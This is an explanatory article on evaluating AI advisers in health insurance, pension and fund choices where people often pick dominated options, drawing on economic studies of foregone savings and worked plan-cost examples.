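# Judging AI advice in markets where people often choose dominated options

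## Dominated options and the difficulty of grading an adviser

When people buy health insurance, put savings into a fund or take out a loan, they usually choose from a menu. Many of these menus include what economists call a dominated option, which is worse than another option on the menu in at least one circumstance and better in none. For example, if two funds track the same share index and differ only in their fees, with one charging 0.1% a year and the other 0.6%, the second is dominated. A saver with $10,000 pays $10 a year for the first fund and $60 for the second, and gets nothing for the extra $50.

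Many people now take such choices to an AI adviser, meaning software that recommends an option. Some advisers are chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, and others are older prediction tools that estimate what each option would cost a given customer. If people in these markets often pick dominated options without noticing, we can learn little about whether an adviser helps by looking at what its users choose or asking how they liked it.

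### A dominated health plan, worked through

Much of the research concerns American health insurance and often uses five terms. The premium is the fixed price of the policy, which the member pays even if they never see a doctor. The deductible is the amount of medical bills the member pays each year before the insurer starts paying. Coinsurance is the percentage of each bill the member pays after meeting the deductible. The out-of-pocket maximum is the most the member pays for covered care in a year, including the deductible and coinsurance but not the premium. The provider network is the set of doctors and hospitals that have a contract with the insurer, and care outside it costs the member more or isn't covered.

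Suppose two plans have the same network and cover the same care. Plan A costs $1,800 a year and has a $1,000 deductible. Plan B costs $2,300 a year and has a $750 deductible. Both pay for all covered care above the deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost under plan A | Total cost under plan B | Loss from holding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,800 | $2,300 | $500 |
| $900 | $2,700 | $3,050 | $350 |
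| $5,000 | $2,800 | $3,050 | $250 |

The buyer of plan B pays $500 more in premium for a lower deductible that can save her at most $250. She loses $500 if her bills are $750 or less. The loss then shrinks dollar for dollar until bills reach $1,000, and stays at $250 above that. We can tell that A is the better buy without knowing how ill she will be or how much she fears a large bill. B is still appealing because a $750 deductible looks like better insurance than a $1,000 one, and many buyers never do the simple arithmetic needed to see that it is a worse deal.

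The one decent argument for B is timing. Someone who gets a large bill in January owes $1,000 under A and $750 under B. If she pays the premium monthly, B costs her about $42 more each month, so the higher premium takes six months to cancel out the $250 she saved. A person with no savings and no access to credit might want that extra time, but she still ends the year $250 worse off, so B is in effect a very expensive short-term loan. A difference in networks would be a more serious complication. If only B covered her own doctor, B would be better in at least one respect and would no longer be dominated.

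Real plans are messier, because many charge coinsurance. Let P be the premium, D the deductible, c the coinsurance rate and M the out-of-pocket maximum. A year with medical bills of s then costs the member

C(s) = P + min{ s, D + c(s − D), M }

One plan dominates another, on money alone, when its C(s) is no higher at any level of s and lower at some level. Comparing costs only in a healthy year and a disastrous one does not establish dominance. Suppose two plans both charge 20% coinsurance and cap out-of-pocket costs at $3,000. Plan A has a $1,000 premium and a $2,000 deductible, and Plan B has a $1,500 premium and a $500 deductible. Plan A costs $500 less both in a year with no bills and in the worst possible year, but it costs $700 more in a year with $2,000 of bills.

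Menus with a dominated plan are common. *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) analysed the plans that American firms offer their employees, using data from the Kaiser Family Foundation (now KFF), a health-policy research group. Where a firm offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan, the high-deductible plan had the lower maximum spending risk 62% of the time. Liu and Sydnor estimate that it dominated the other plan at roughly half of firms. They find support for two explanations, one of which is adverse selection. Customers with higher medical costs choose more generous plans, which raises those plans' prices. If the price rises far enough, the difference in premiums exceeds anything the lower deductible could save. A dominated plan does no harm if nobody chooses it, but at one large firm most employees chose one.

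### Foregone savings

Dominance is yes-or-no, so it doesn't measure how much a mistake costs. To measure that, researchers need each option's expected cost, which is the premium or fee plus the average of what the person is likely to pay later, estimated before anyone knows the outcome. Foregone savings are the yearly expected cost of the chosen option minus that of the cheapest suitable one.

If a buyer has a 50% chance of no medical bills next year, a 30% chance of $900 and a 20% chance of $5,000, her expected cost is $2,270 under plan A and $2,675 under plan B. Choosing B would cost her $405 more a year on average.

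The measure also works where no plan dominates, but it needs more care. If plan A's deductible rises to $2,000, B becomes cheaper in any year with more than $1,250 of bills. With the same odds, A's expected cost is still $205 lower. But a bad year would now cost her $750 more under A than under B, and a cautious person could sensibly pay $205 for protection against that. The $205 is therefore waste only if she doesn't value the protection, unlike the $405 in the first case, which is waste either way.

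Realised cost, the amount a person actually paid over the period, is a poor way to judge a single buyer's choice because it includes luck. A healthy member of plan B pays $2,300 for the year, while a member of the original plan A who runs up $5,000 in hospital bills pays $2,800. Comparing those totals would make B look better by $500. Averaging over large, similar groups removes much of the luck, but one customer's bill can't show whether the advice was good.

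### Good recommendations and followed recommendations

Advice can fail because the adviser suggests a poor option or because the person ignores a good one. Recommendation quality is how good the suggested option is, whether or not anyone follows it. Uptake is the share of people who use the advice, or the share of the recommended change that they carry out.

An invented case shows why an evaluator needs both. Suppose everyone in a group is in plan B and forgoes the $405 of savings worked out above. Adviser X recommends plan A to all of them, and 20% follow its advice. Adviser Y recommends A to 60% of them and B to the rest, and 80% follow its advice. X saves the average person $81 a year and Y saves $194, so the adviser with the worse recommendations does more good. If the same people start in plan A instead, X harms no one, but Y moves 32% of them into the dominated plan, at an average loss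 of $130 per person across the group.

An evaluator who saw only the first group's final choices would pick Y and would not know what to fix in either adviser. X needs a better way to present its advice, or a simpler way for people to act on it. Y needs to give better advice, and the flaws in its advice are more dangerous because it is persuasive.

The quality of a recommendation also depends on what the adviser learns about the person. Bobbi Rebell, a certified financial planner, told the Associated Press (2026) that AI "doesn't really know your life" and does not ask all the questions. For a health plan, the missing questions would be about the person's regular drugs and doctors, and an adviser working from the wrong list of prescriptions will give a bad recommendation even if its arithmetic is correct.

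### Grades that rest on the user's own judgment

It is uncertain how many people already use AI for these choices. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans on October 7–9, 2026, sponsored by the health insurance broker eHealth, 48% had used an AI tool to review health insurance offerings, as Casolo reported in *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (2026). That looks high next to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), which found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. The KFF figure comes from a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults, described in SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, but it covers health information rather than plan choice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, a total that includes claims and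 billing as well as plan comparison. The evidence on financial decisions is firmer. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup poll of 5,075 US adults in which 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools, which works out at 13% or 14% of all adults. Brokers use AI too. eHealth's AI voice agent, Alice, prescreens callers on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, as Vartabedian describes in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (2026).

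Firms that run such systems tend to grade them by what users choose, how users rate them, or whether users stay. Suppose an adviser recommends plan B to a woman who has asked for a low deductible, and she enrols. In March she has an operation, pays $750, and is relieved that the insurer covers the rest. She gives the adviser five stars and renews in the autumn. The adviser scores perfectly on all three measures, even though she has spent $250 more that year than she would have under plan A. She cannot learn this from her own experience, because she never sees plan A's bill.

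Alice, which screens callers and handles routine service questions for eHealth, is a useful case because the company has published results. eHealth uses separate machine-learning software to match people to plans, and also has licensed human agents. eHealth (2025) reported that 77% of callers rated Alice "exceptional". Of the after-hours callers who spoke to Alice, 30.9% expressed interest in purchasing a plan, compared with 24.4% for human screeners. eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026) reported enrolment rates of 24.8% with the AI agent and 22.3% with human screeners. Neither release describes random assignment of callers, so part of the gap may come from who calls at what hour.

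Even if Alice caused the whole difference, the figures would show only that more callers enrolled in a plan. A switch from plan B to plan A counts as one enrolment, as does a switch from A to B. The broker, eHealth, also earns its money from enrolments. It receives a fixed, regulated amount per member for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that people can take in place of the public programme. A fixed payment gives eHealth less reason to steer callers towards a particular plan, but it still benefits from enrolling them in some plan.

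Better experiments would fix only part of this. Kumar (2025), eHealth's vice president of product and AI, advises companies to run controlled A/B tests of their voice agents, in which different callers get different prompts, voices or scripts, and to collect feedback after each call. If callers are assigned at random, such a test can establish which script produced more enrolments or higher ratings. This is sensible enough guidance for running a call centre, but it isn't enough to grade the advice, because it doesn't assess whether the extra enrolments were in good plans.

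Ratings are also a flawed measure, since people can be satisfied with a plan for reasons unrelated to its price. In eHealth's *Health Insurance Open Enrollment* (2025), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, 88% were satisfied with their health insurance, while 73% had delayed or skipped medical care because of the cost. Retention is an even weaker measure. careCycle, a start-up that sells AI agents for Medicare, advertises a 37% improvement in 90-day retention and a fivefold increase in after-hours conversion. Customers may stay because the plan suits them, or out of inertia, keeping an earlier choice after better options have appeared. A customer who kept plan B for ten years without looking at other plans would still count as retained.

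An evaluator also can't judge AI advice simply by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. Kemp reports that 21% of financially stressed guidance-seekers used AI, compared with 15% of the financially fulfilled, Gallup's term for people whose finances support the life they want. For professional advisers, the figures were 14% and 60%. A raw comparison of clients' finances would therefore favor the professionals over the chatbots even if their advice were no better. Use is also a poor sign of trust, since only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

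The eHealth release that gives the enrolment figures also includes something closer to a proper measure. For each Medicare Advantage customer who came to compare plans, eHealth estimated the yearly cost of the current plan and subtracted the cost of the cheapest plan with similar benefits in the area. The average difference was $1,676. This is nearly a calculation of foregone savings, and it includes more than the premium. Premiums alone would hardly distinguish the plans, since 88% of those that customers selected for 2026 had no monthly premium. The release attributes the savings partly to lower costs for medical care, but its description of the method lists only premiums and estimated drug costs, not doctor or hospital bills.

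The larger problem is that the $1,676 average compares customers' old plans with the cheapest ones and doesn't account for the plans they went on to choose. Someone who kept the old plan adds as much to the average as someone who switched to the best plan available. If eHealth randomly assigned callers to Alice or a person and ran the same calculation on each group's new plans, it could see which group chose plans closer in cost to the cheapest.

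## What account records show about dominated choices

Economists have often run the calculation that eHealth left unfinished, comparing the option each person chose with the best one available. They use account records, which employers, banks and pension providers keep on what people chose and paid. These records cover choices made with real money, including those of people who would never answer a survey.

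### One employer and 48 health plans

The clearest case comes from a large American firm that let employees build their own health plan. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) analysed the choices of 23,894 of them. Employees chose among four deductibles, three out-of-pocket maximums, two coinsurance rates and two charges for doctor visits, which gave 48 possible plans. The plans were otherwise alike, so the only benefit of a higher premium was paying a smaller share of the medical bills.

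Twelve of the 48 plans had the highest deductible. Each of the other 36 matched one of those twelve in everything but deductible and premium, and 35 of the 36 were dominated. As with plan B in the earlier example, the extra premium was more than the lower deductible could ever save.

Sixty-one percent of the employees chose a dominated plan. The average loss was $372 a year, and the excess spending equaled 24% of the premiums on the chosen plans. Someone picking at random from the 48 plans would have chosen a dominated one 73% of the time, so the employees did only somewhat better than chance.

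Tax explains a few of these choices. American employees usually pay premiums out of untaxed wages but often pay medical bills out of taxed income, so a dollar of premium costs them less than a dollar of deductible. For someone who pays 25% tax, the $500 of extra premium for plan B costs $375 in take-home pay, which is still more than the $250 it can save. If the extra premium were $300, it would cost only $225 after tax, and plan B would no longer be dominated. When Bhargava and colleagues allowed for tax, they still found 55% of employees in dominated plans.

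Low earners were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and the same loss takes a larger share of their pay. Even after a year in a dominated plan, most employees did not switch to a better one.

### Could people prefer the dominated plan?

The main objection is that some employees may have chosen the lower-deductible plan knowing it would cost them more. A deductible brings bills when someone is already ill, and a person might willingly pay a few hundred dollars a year to keep her costs steady or to avoid weighing the price of each doctor's visit. She would then have less money but would not be worse off by her own standards.

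Bhargava and colleagues replied with experiments in which participants made hypothetical choices between plans. In one, a simpler menu helped little, which suggests that employees' mistakes did not come only from having 48 plans to compare. In another, spelling out the financial consequences of each plan cut the share of participants choosing a dominated plan from 48% to 18%. Someone who knowingly pays to avoid a deductible already understands those consequences, so spelling them out gives her no reason to switch. The drop therefore suggests that about five in eight dominated choices in the experiment came from not understanding the plans.

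That is decent evidence of confusion, but it doesn't prove that the firm's own employees were confused. The participants had no money at stake, and spelling out the costs may have led some of them to try to minimise total cost even if they had cared about something else before. The 18% who stuck with a dominated plan may have disliked deductibles, or may still not have understood the explanation.

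### How often employers offer such menus

Few employers offer 48 plans, but Handel (2013) had already found employees in dominated plans at another firm, and Liu and Sydnor, whose survey of American employers appears above, show that menus with a dominated plan are common. The 2020 manuscript of their study compares the two plans offered by each of 331 firms in 2015. At 37% of the firms, the high-deductible plan cost the employee less at every level of medical bills, so the other plan was dominated in the strict sense.

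The larger figure, 53%, comes from a looser standard. At some firms, the high-deductible plan cost less in a year without bills and in the worst possible year, but more somewhere in between. Liu and Sydnor also counted such a plan as dominant if anyone who dislikes risk, even slightly, should still prefer it given the odds of each level of bills.

The sums are larger than at the 48-plan firm. Across all 331 firms, an employee with typical medical risks could expect to save $569 a year by taking the high-deductible plan, and at the firms with a strictly dominated plan the average saving was $1,121. Even for a person with a very strong dislike of risk, the high-deductible plan was worth over $400 more on average. Still, "always take the high deductible" is not a safe rule for an adviser, because about a third of the firms offered a real trade-off, and at 2% of them the high-deductible plan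 was the dominated one.

Employees did respond to better terms, but at firms where the high-deductible plan strictly dominated, more than half were still in the worse plan. The high-deductible plan attracted 47% of employees on average at these firms, compared with 25% at firms with a real trade-off. These figures come from each firm's report of its total enrolment, so they can't show which employees chose badly.

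How many plans count as dominated depends heavily on how employees value employer payments into a health savings account, or HSA. Many high-deductible plans come with an HSA, which holds untaxed money for medical bills. Employers often contribute, and the money belongs to the employee. Liu and Sydnor treat an employer's payment into an HSA as equivalent to a cut in the premium. They explain dominated menus by adverse selection and by the fact that some firms seem to use HSA payments to favour the high-deductible plan on purpose. If every firm contributed equally to both plans, the number of strictly dominated plans would fall by a little under half.

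Among the 284 firms whose high-deductible plan came with an HSA, the share with a strictly dominated plan falls from 36% to 12% if employees overlook the employer's payment into the account. Liu and Sydnor also borrowed two estimates of how much people dislike managing an HSA. Under the low estimate, about $78 a year, 31% of all the firms still had a strictly dominated plan, but only 4% did under the high one, about $1,110 a year. Managing a savings account is unlikely to be that much trouble, so part of the high estimate probably reflects confusion about what the account is. But a researcher who has only enrolment data can't separate that confusion from a real dislike of the paperwork.

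The survey doesn't describe provider networks, so the comparison also assumes that the high-deductible plan's network is at least as good as the other plan's. Earlier studies of single firms support this assumption, but it may not hold for every one of the 331 firms.

### Whether the same people lose money elsewhere

In *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024) used the records of a large public university from 2014 to 2017 to study whether people who choose a dominated health plan also forgo money in other accounts. The university offered three health plans with the same provider network. Most employees chose one of the two more generous plans and paid an average of $1,700 a year extra for it.

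The 2015 prices show how this could happen. For an employee and spouse, the annual premium was $2,904 for the high-coverage plan, $1,092 for the medium one and $360 for the low one. The deductibles were $500, $1,000 and $4,000. The low-coverage plan looks frightening to anyone who overlooks the $1,500 the university put into the HSA of each employee who took it. With that contribution and the lower premium, the couple would be $4,044 better off than under the high-coverage plan before any medical bills, while their deductible would be only $3,500 higher.

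The low-coverage plan had a $2,232 head start over the medium plan but a deductible $3,000 higher, so it may have cost more in some years. Leive and colleagues compare the whole spread of likely costs instead of requiring a plan to cost less at every level of medical bills. By that standard, the low-coverage plan was better for almost all employees.

The university also added 50 cents to every dollar that employees paid into a voluntary retirement account, up to a limit. Employees owned the matching money immediately and could borrow against their own contributions. Over a third contributed nothing and so received no match. People in dominated health plans were 29% more likely to forgo the match than people who had avoided those plans. Employees who chose a dominated plan and also forwent the match gave up more than $7,000 on average over the four years, assuming they could have put the insurance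 savings into their retirement accounts. They tended to have lower pay and less education, and were more likely to be women or non-white. Leive and colleagues found the same link between health plan and retirement choices in survey data from ten other universities.

Andersen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Are People Systematically Inactive Across Financial Decisions?*, used Danish records to follow how people responded when the government changed pension incentives and when falling interest rates made it worthwhile to refinance a mortgage. People who failed to act in one case were not systematically inactive in the other.

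The two findings may be compatible. The Danish study is about failing to respond when circumstances change, which may depend on what else is going on in a person's life that month. At the university, knowledge played a large part. Employees who understood HSAs were also more likely to know about the retirement match, and a lack of such knowledge could well affect one decision after another. Neither result would let an adviser use people's mistakes with one product to identify who needs help with another, and a 29% difference is far too small for that purpose.

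### Funds, pensions, credit cards and college places

Investors often pay high fees for index funds, even though these are much simpler than health insurance and about as simple as investments get. The fund industry argues that expensive funds come with better service or advice, which is hard to rule out from account records alone.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, used an experiment to rule out fund companies' service as a reason for choosing more expensive funds. They asked 730 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The experimenters handled the investments, so participants received no service from the fund companies. Each of the 391 Harvard staff members received any gain on their portfolio over one month, and could expect to earn $94 more from the cheapest fund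 than from the most expensive. The other participants were mostly MBA students at Wharton and college students at Harvard. One of them, drawn at random, received any gain on their portfolio over a year.

Almost none of the participants put everything in the cheapest fund, which was the best choice. Some received only the funds' prospectuses. Others also received a one-page sheet that listed each fund's fees and explained their cost in dollars. The table shows the average fee in each group, including the funds' upfront sales charges.

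| Participants | Lowest possible fee | Fee from choosing at random | Average fee with prospectuses only | Average fee with the fee sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $431 | $456 | $432 |
| MBA students | $309 | $443 | $421 | $366 |
| College students | $309 | $443 | $431 | $410 |

With only the prospectuses, the staff did worse than if they had chosen at random. The fee sheet cut the MBA students' avoidable fees by about half but the staff's by only 12%, and its effect on the small college group could have been due to chance. Even with the sheet, 81% of the MBA students and 90% of the others failed to choose the cheapest portfolio.

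Participants seem to have chased past returns. Each prospectus gave the fund's annual return over a long period, usually since its launch, and the funds had launched at different times. On the students' menu, one of the expensive funds had a listed return of 5.9% a year and the cheapest had 1.3%, largely because the index stood at 757 when the first fund began and at 1,047 when the second did. The listed return reflects when the fund opened and is almost no help in predicting what it will earn next year. Choi and colleagues had picked the menu so that high returns went with high fees, which makes this a harder test than many investors face. Participants who paid higher fees were also less confident that they had chosen well, so they had some sense of the problem but couldn't fix it.

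Outside the laboratory, the loss per investor is smaller. Choi and colleagues calculate from fund data that in 2007 ordinary investors in S&P 500 index funds paid $206 million more in expenses than they would have in the cheapest fund without a sales charge. That is 0.12% of the money invested, or $12 a year on $10,000. The figure excludes sales charges, and some of those investors may have received services they valued.

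Pension records give a cleaner test with real money. Many American employers match what workers pay into a retirement account, but a young worker can have a good reason to forgo the match, because withdrawing the money early usually brings a tax penalty. The penalty no longer applies after age 59½, so Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, looked at older employees in seven companies who fully owned their match and could withdraw money for any reason without penalty. They could pay in, collect the match and take the money straight out. At the average firm, 36% of these employees contributed too little to get the full match. They gave up an average of $507 a year, or 1.6% of their pay.

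Credit cards allow a similar check, because someone who owes money on two cards should pay the minimum on both and put any extra money towards the one with the higher interest rate. Moving £100 of repayment from a card that charges 18% to one that charges 24% saves about £6 over a year and costs nothing. Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, linked the accounts of British people who held several cards. Those with two cards should have put about 97% of their payments above the minimum on the more expensive one, but put only about half there. They tended to split payments in proportion to what they owed, so a person who owed £2,000 on one card and £1,000 on the other would send roughly two-thirds of the money to the first, whichever card charged more. They did no better when more money was at stake, which makes it hard to argue that they had judged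 the saving too small to bother with.

Hungarian college applicants send a ranked list of degree programmes to a central admissions system, and can list the same programme both with state funding and without it. Adding the funded version is free and doesn't reduce the chance of getting the unfunded one. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that at least a tenth of applicants in 2013 had given up a free chance at a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars. The stakes seemed to matter, because more applicants left funded places off their lists when a reform made those places much harder to win in some subjects. An applicant who is sure she'd be turned down expects to lose little by not applying for funding, but some who didn't apply would have got it.

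### Why the cause is hard to find

Apart from doubts about networks and services, each of these studies can show that people gave up money. It is much harder to tell why from account records, because they look the same for someone who misread the options and someone who knowingly paid for peace of mind.

Leive and colleagues learned more than most researchers because they could add a survey of the university's employees to its records. They showed each respondent the same health plans twice, once as the usual list of premiums and deductibles and once as a bar graph of total costs. The graph lowered the probability of choosing a dominated plan by 17%, a much weaker effect than Bhargava and colleagues had found when they spelled out the consequences. Respondents who switched to a better plan after seeing the graph were also more likely to be in a dominated plan in real life, as we would expect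 if they had chosen it out of confusion.

But many respondents did not switch. Some said they would pay a higher premium to avoid thinking about money each time they needed care. Others were short of cash. Employees who doubted they could find $2,000 for an emergency within a month were more than twice as likely to both choose a dominated plan and forgo the retirement match. The link shrank by half once Leive and colleagues accounted for what people knew about their benefits and finance in general. Some of those employees may therefore have worried about cash because they didn't know about the HSA money. The need to borrow at high interest to pay medical bills could explain only 5% to 10% of the dominated choices.

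Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why low earners did worse. At the end of the survey, respondents could earn extra money by answering more questions about insurance and saving. Those with lower incomes were more likely to try them, but less likely to answer correctly.

Married Americans can miss out on matching money by saving in the account of the spouse whose employer matches less. In *Efficiency in Household Decision Making*, Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea (2025) found that inertia, automatic enrolment and simple rules of thumb could not explain this. It was more common among couples who showed signs of weaker commitment to the marriage. A wife who expects a divorce may prefer a smaller sum in her own name, so the choice could be sensible for her even though the household loses money.

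The cause of a dominated choice matters to anyone who builds or grades an adviser, because explaining the arithmetic can only help people who got it wrong, and even for them it may not be enough. Choi and colleagues used a survey to explain to older employees how much matching money they were giving up. Contributions among those who completed it rose by 0.67% of income, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

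## Standards for calling one choice better than another

Economists usually infer what is good for someone from what she chooses. If she takes option x when she could have had y, they infer that she prefers x and count her as better off with it. This method, called revealed preference, draws on what people know about their own lives that no outsider can see, and it spares economists from deciding what other people ought to want. A woman who pays $200 more for a plan that includes her own doctor has shown that keeping the doctor is worth at least $200 to her.

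The same reasoning implies that someone who picks plan B over plan A from the first section wants to be $250 to $500 poorer. It would also give every adviser a perfect score, because whichever plan she ends up choosing counts as better for her, even if the adviser talked her out of A and into B.

A person's choices can also contradict each other. In the survey by Leive and colleagues, some university employees switched to a better plan once they saw the costs as a graph, so their two choices can't both reflect what they want.

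### Which choices to count

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to keep choice as the guide to welfare even when people contradict themselves. The approach belongs to behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge what is good for people who don't choose consistently. It separates the options on a menu from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as how a page presents the options or which one is labelled the current plan. A feature is part of the option if it would stay the same when somebody else made the choice for her. A red car is red whoever picks it, so the colour is part of the option. The layout of the page she was reading is a condition, because it would no longer apply if somebody else chose.

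Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel show that the resulting ranking is never circular, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x. They also show that no other rule can rank more pairs without overruling some of the person's choices.

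Because the rule is so cautious, it can fail to rank a plan below one that always costs less. Suppose an employee picks plan B from the usual list and plan A from a table of total costs. She has chosen each plan when the other was available, so the rule can't rank them, although B costs her at least $250 more whatever happens. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let analysts leave out some choices, such as those made in situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". If the usual list is judged confusing, only her choice from the table counts and A is better, so the verdict depends on who makes that judgment.

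Bernheim and Rangel don't think choices alone can always show which option is better for someone. A person might decide on Monday to save Friday's pay, then spend it on Friday. One analyst would trust the Monday choice because she made it calmly, while another would trust the Friday choice because only then could she feel what the money was worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel would count both choices as evidence and accept that there is no clear answer.

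With health plans, an analyst can at least check whether people understood the options. If someone believes plan B will save her money in a bad year, she is wrong about a fact, and leaving out her choice doesn't impose anyone else's tastes on her. It is harder to justify leaving out the choice of someone who knows the costs and still prefers a low deductible.

An evaluator should have no stake in the results and should decide which choices to count before seeing them. Otherwise, a company that sells an AI adviser could argue that people who use its software are informed and people who don't are confused. Every switch the software caused would then be an improvement by definition.

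### Comparing the options themselves

An evaluator can avoid some of this by comparing the options directly. Dominance requires the fewest assumptions. If two plans differ only in cost, calling the cheaper one better assumes only that people prefer having more money to having less.

We can test the limits of dominance as a standard by adding a plan C to the earlier menu. Plan C has the same network and coverage, a $1,300 premium and a $3,000 deductible. The odds of each level of medical bills are unchanged.

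| Plan | Total cost with no bills (50% chance) | Total cost with $900 of bills (30%) | Total cost with $5,000 of bills (20%) | Expected cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,800 | $2,700 | $2,800 | $2,270 | 222,100 |
| B | $2,300 | $3,050 | $3,050 | $2,675 | 140,625 |
| C | $1,300 | $2,200 | $4,300 | $2,170 | 1,286,100 |

Plan A still dominates plan B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C is cheaper in years with less than $1,500 of bills and A is cheaper in years with more.

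Ranking plans by expected cost favours C, which costs $100 less than A on average. But the evaluator must know the odds of each level of bills and assume that losing a dollar hurts no more in a bad year than in a good one. The second assumption is doubtful, since the buyer of C has a one-in-five chance of paying $1,500 more than she would under A.

Second-order stochastic dominance, the looser test that Liu and Sydnor applied to employers' menus, falls between dominance and expected cost. Under this test, one plan is better than another if everyone who dislikes risk would prefer it, so the evaluator needs to know the odds but not how much the person dislikes risk. The test can't rank A and C, because someone who barely minds risk would take C for its lower average cost and someone who minds it a lot would take A.

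To choose between them, the evaluator has to put a price on risk. A common way is to rank plans by

risk-adjusted cost = μ + (r/2)σ²

Here μ is the expected cost. The variance, σ², is the average squared difference between the cost and μ, so it is larger when costs are more spread out. The number r measures how much the person dislikes risk, and is zero for someone who doesn't mind it.

The formula comes from a standard model of how people value money. In this model, a person with wealth W who pays a cost C gets satisfaction of −exp(−r(W − C)), so each extra dollar of cost lowers her satisfaction by more than the last. If C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², her average satisfaction is −exp(−rW) × exp(rμ + r²σ²/2), which is highest when μ + (r/2)σ² is lowest.

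Plan C has the lower risk-adjusted cost when

2,170 + (r/2)(1,286,100) < 2,270 + (r/2)(222,100)

This simplifies to r < 200/1,064,000, or about 0.00019. C is better than A below that value and worse above it. The formula is only an approximation because the costs in the example don't follow a bell curve, but working directly from the satisfaction function gives a similar threshold of about 0.00017.

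These values of r are easier to understand as a bet. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone loses $1,000 or nothing, an average loss of $500. Someone at the threshold would pay about $524 to avoid the toss. Someone who would pay only $515 should take plan C, and someone who would pay $535 should take plan A. Hardly anyone knows their attitude to risk that precisely, and an adviser can't determine it that precisely from two questions.

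Plan B is never the best of the three, because Plan A is cheaper in every column of the table. But B's costs vary less than A's, so the formula ranks B first when r is above about 0.0099. Someone with that r would pay about $930 to avoid the coin toss, and even she would be better off with A. The formula gets this wrong because it penalizes all variation, including the variation that comes from A being especially cheap in a healthy year. An evaluator should therefore remove dominated plans first and use the formula only on the rest.

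An evaluator can mark down an adviser for recommending plan B without knowing the buyer's tastes, but he needs to know how she feels about risk before marking it down for recommending A or C. In this example, choosing wrongly between A and C doesn't cost much. A buyer who doesn't mind risk loses $100 a year by taking A instead of C, and one with an r of 0.0003 loses the equivalent of about $60 by taking C instead of A. Either would lose about $400 or more by taking B instead of the plan that suits her best. A much more cautious buyer would lose more from C, so an adviser should still ask about savings and risk before recommending it.

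### Testing the choice of Medicare drug plans

In 2006 Medicare began to cover prescription drugs through private plans, in a programme called Part D. A typical member could choose from more than 40 plans that covered only drugs. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records to study which plans 477,393 people chose that year. They used each person's prescriptions to calculate what she would have paid under every such plan in her area.

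Only 12.2% of people chose the cheapest plan. On average, they could have cut their total spending on premiums and drugs by 30.9%. These figures are based on the drugs people actually bought in 2006, so they partly reflect events nobody could have foreseen. But when Abaluck and Gruber used the previous year's drugs instead, or predicted the 2006 costs from them, people's choices looked even worse.

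Caution explains little of the loss. To measure risk, Abaluck and Gruber matched each person with 200 others who had bought a similar amount of drugs in 2005, then calculated what each of the 200 would have paid under each plan in 2006. They counted a plan as an acceptable alternative only if its costs varied no more than those of the plan the person had chosen. Over 70% of people could have picked a cheaper plan that met this test, and the typical saving was 23.3%. This standard is weaker than dominance, because a plan can cost less on average and vary no more, but still cost more in some years.

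The risk formula also implies that a well-informed buyer should treat a dollar of premium the same as a dollar of expected drug bills, since either leaves her a dollar poorer. She should care about a plan's deductible and other financial features only for their effect on her own costs, and she should prefer costs that vary less. Abaluck and Gruber estimated how much weight people gave each of these factors when choosing a plan. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) later used the same approach to test plans that people had chosen with a broker's help.

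In the estimates that allowed for the insurer's brand, people gave a dollar of premium more than five times the weight of a dollar of drug bills. They also paid for features that were worth little to them. Many plans had a "donut hole", a middle range of spending that the plan didn't cover. People would pay over $300 a year in extra premium to fill this gap, beyond what filling it would save them, though it lowered drug bills by only about $99 on average. They would also pay about $80 beyond the savings to get rid of a $250 deductible.

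The evidence on risk is weaker, as Abaluck and Gruber acknowledge. In their main estimates, people seemed not to care about variance. When they allowed for people knowing more about their future drug needs than the records showed, r rose to about 0.00023. Two simpler estimates in the same comparison were 0.000001 and 0.00003. Plan C is better than plan A under the two lower estimates but worse under the highest. The exercise is also somewhat circular, because these values of r come from the same choices that the researchers suspect of being mistaken.

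The value of r makes little difference to the overall result. Abaluck and Gruber ranked plans by cost, risk and Medicare's quality ratings, and calculated that people would have gained the equivalent of 27% of their total costs by choosing the best plan. When they assumed that r was 0.0003, the gain was 27.6%.

### Mistakes or unmeasured tastes

*Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers, 2016), a comment on the earlier article, argued that much of this loss may not be real. The records don't show everything people care about in a plan, such as whether the insurer answers the phone or whether a nearby pharmacy accepts the plan. If someone pays $100 more for a plan because their pharmacy accepts it, a researcher who doesn't know that will count the $100 as wasted.

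Ketcham and colleagues tested whether any consistent set of tastes could explain each choice. A choice failed only if another plan was at least as good in every respect they counted and better in at least one. They found that 79% of the choices people made from 2006 to 2010 passed.

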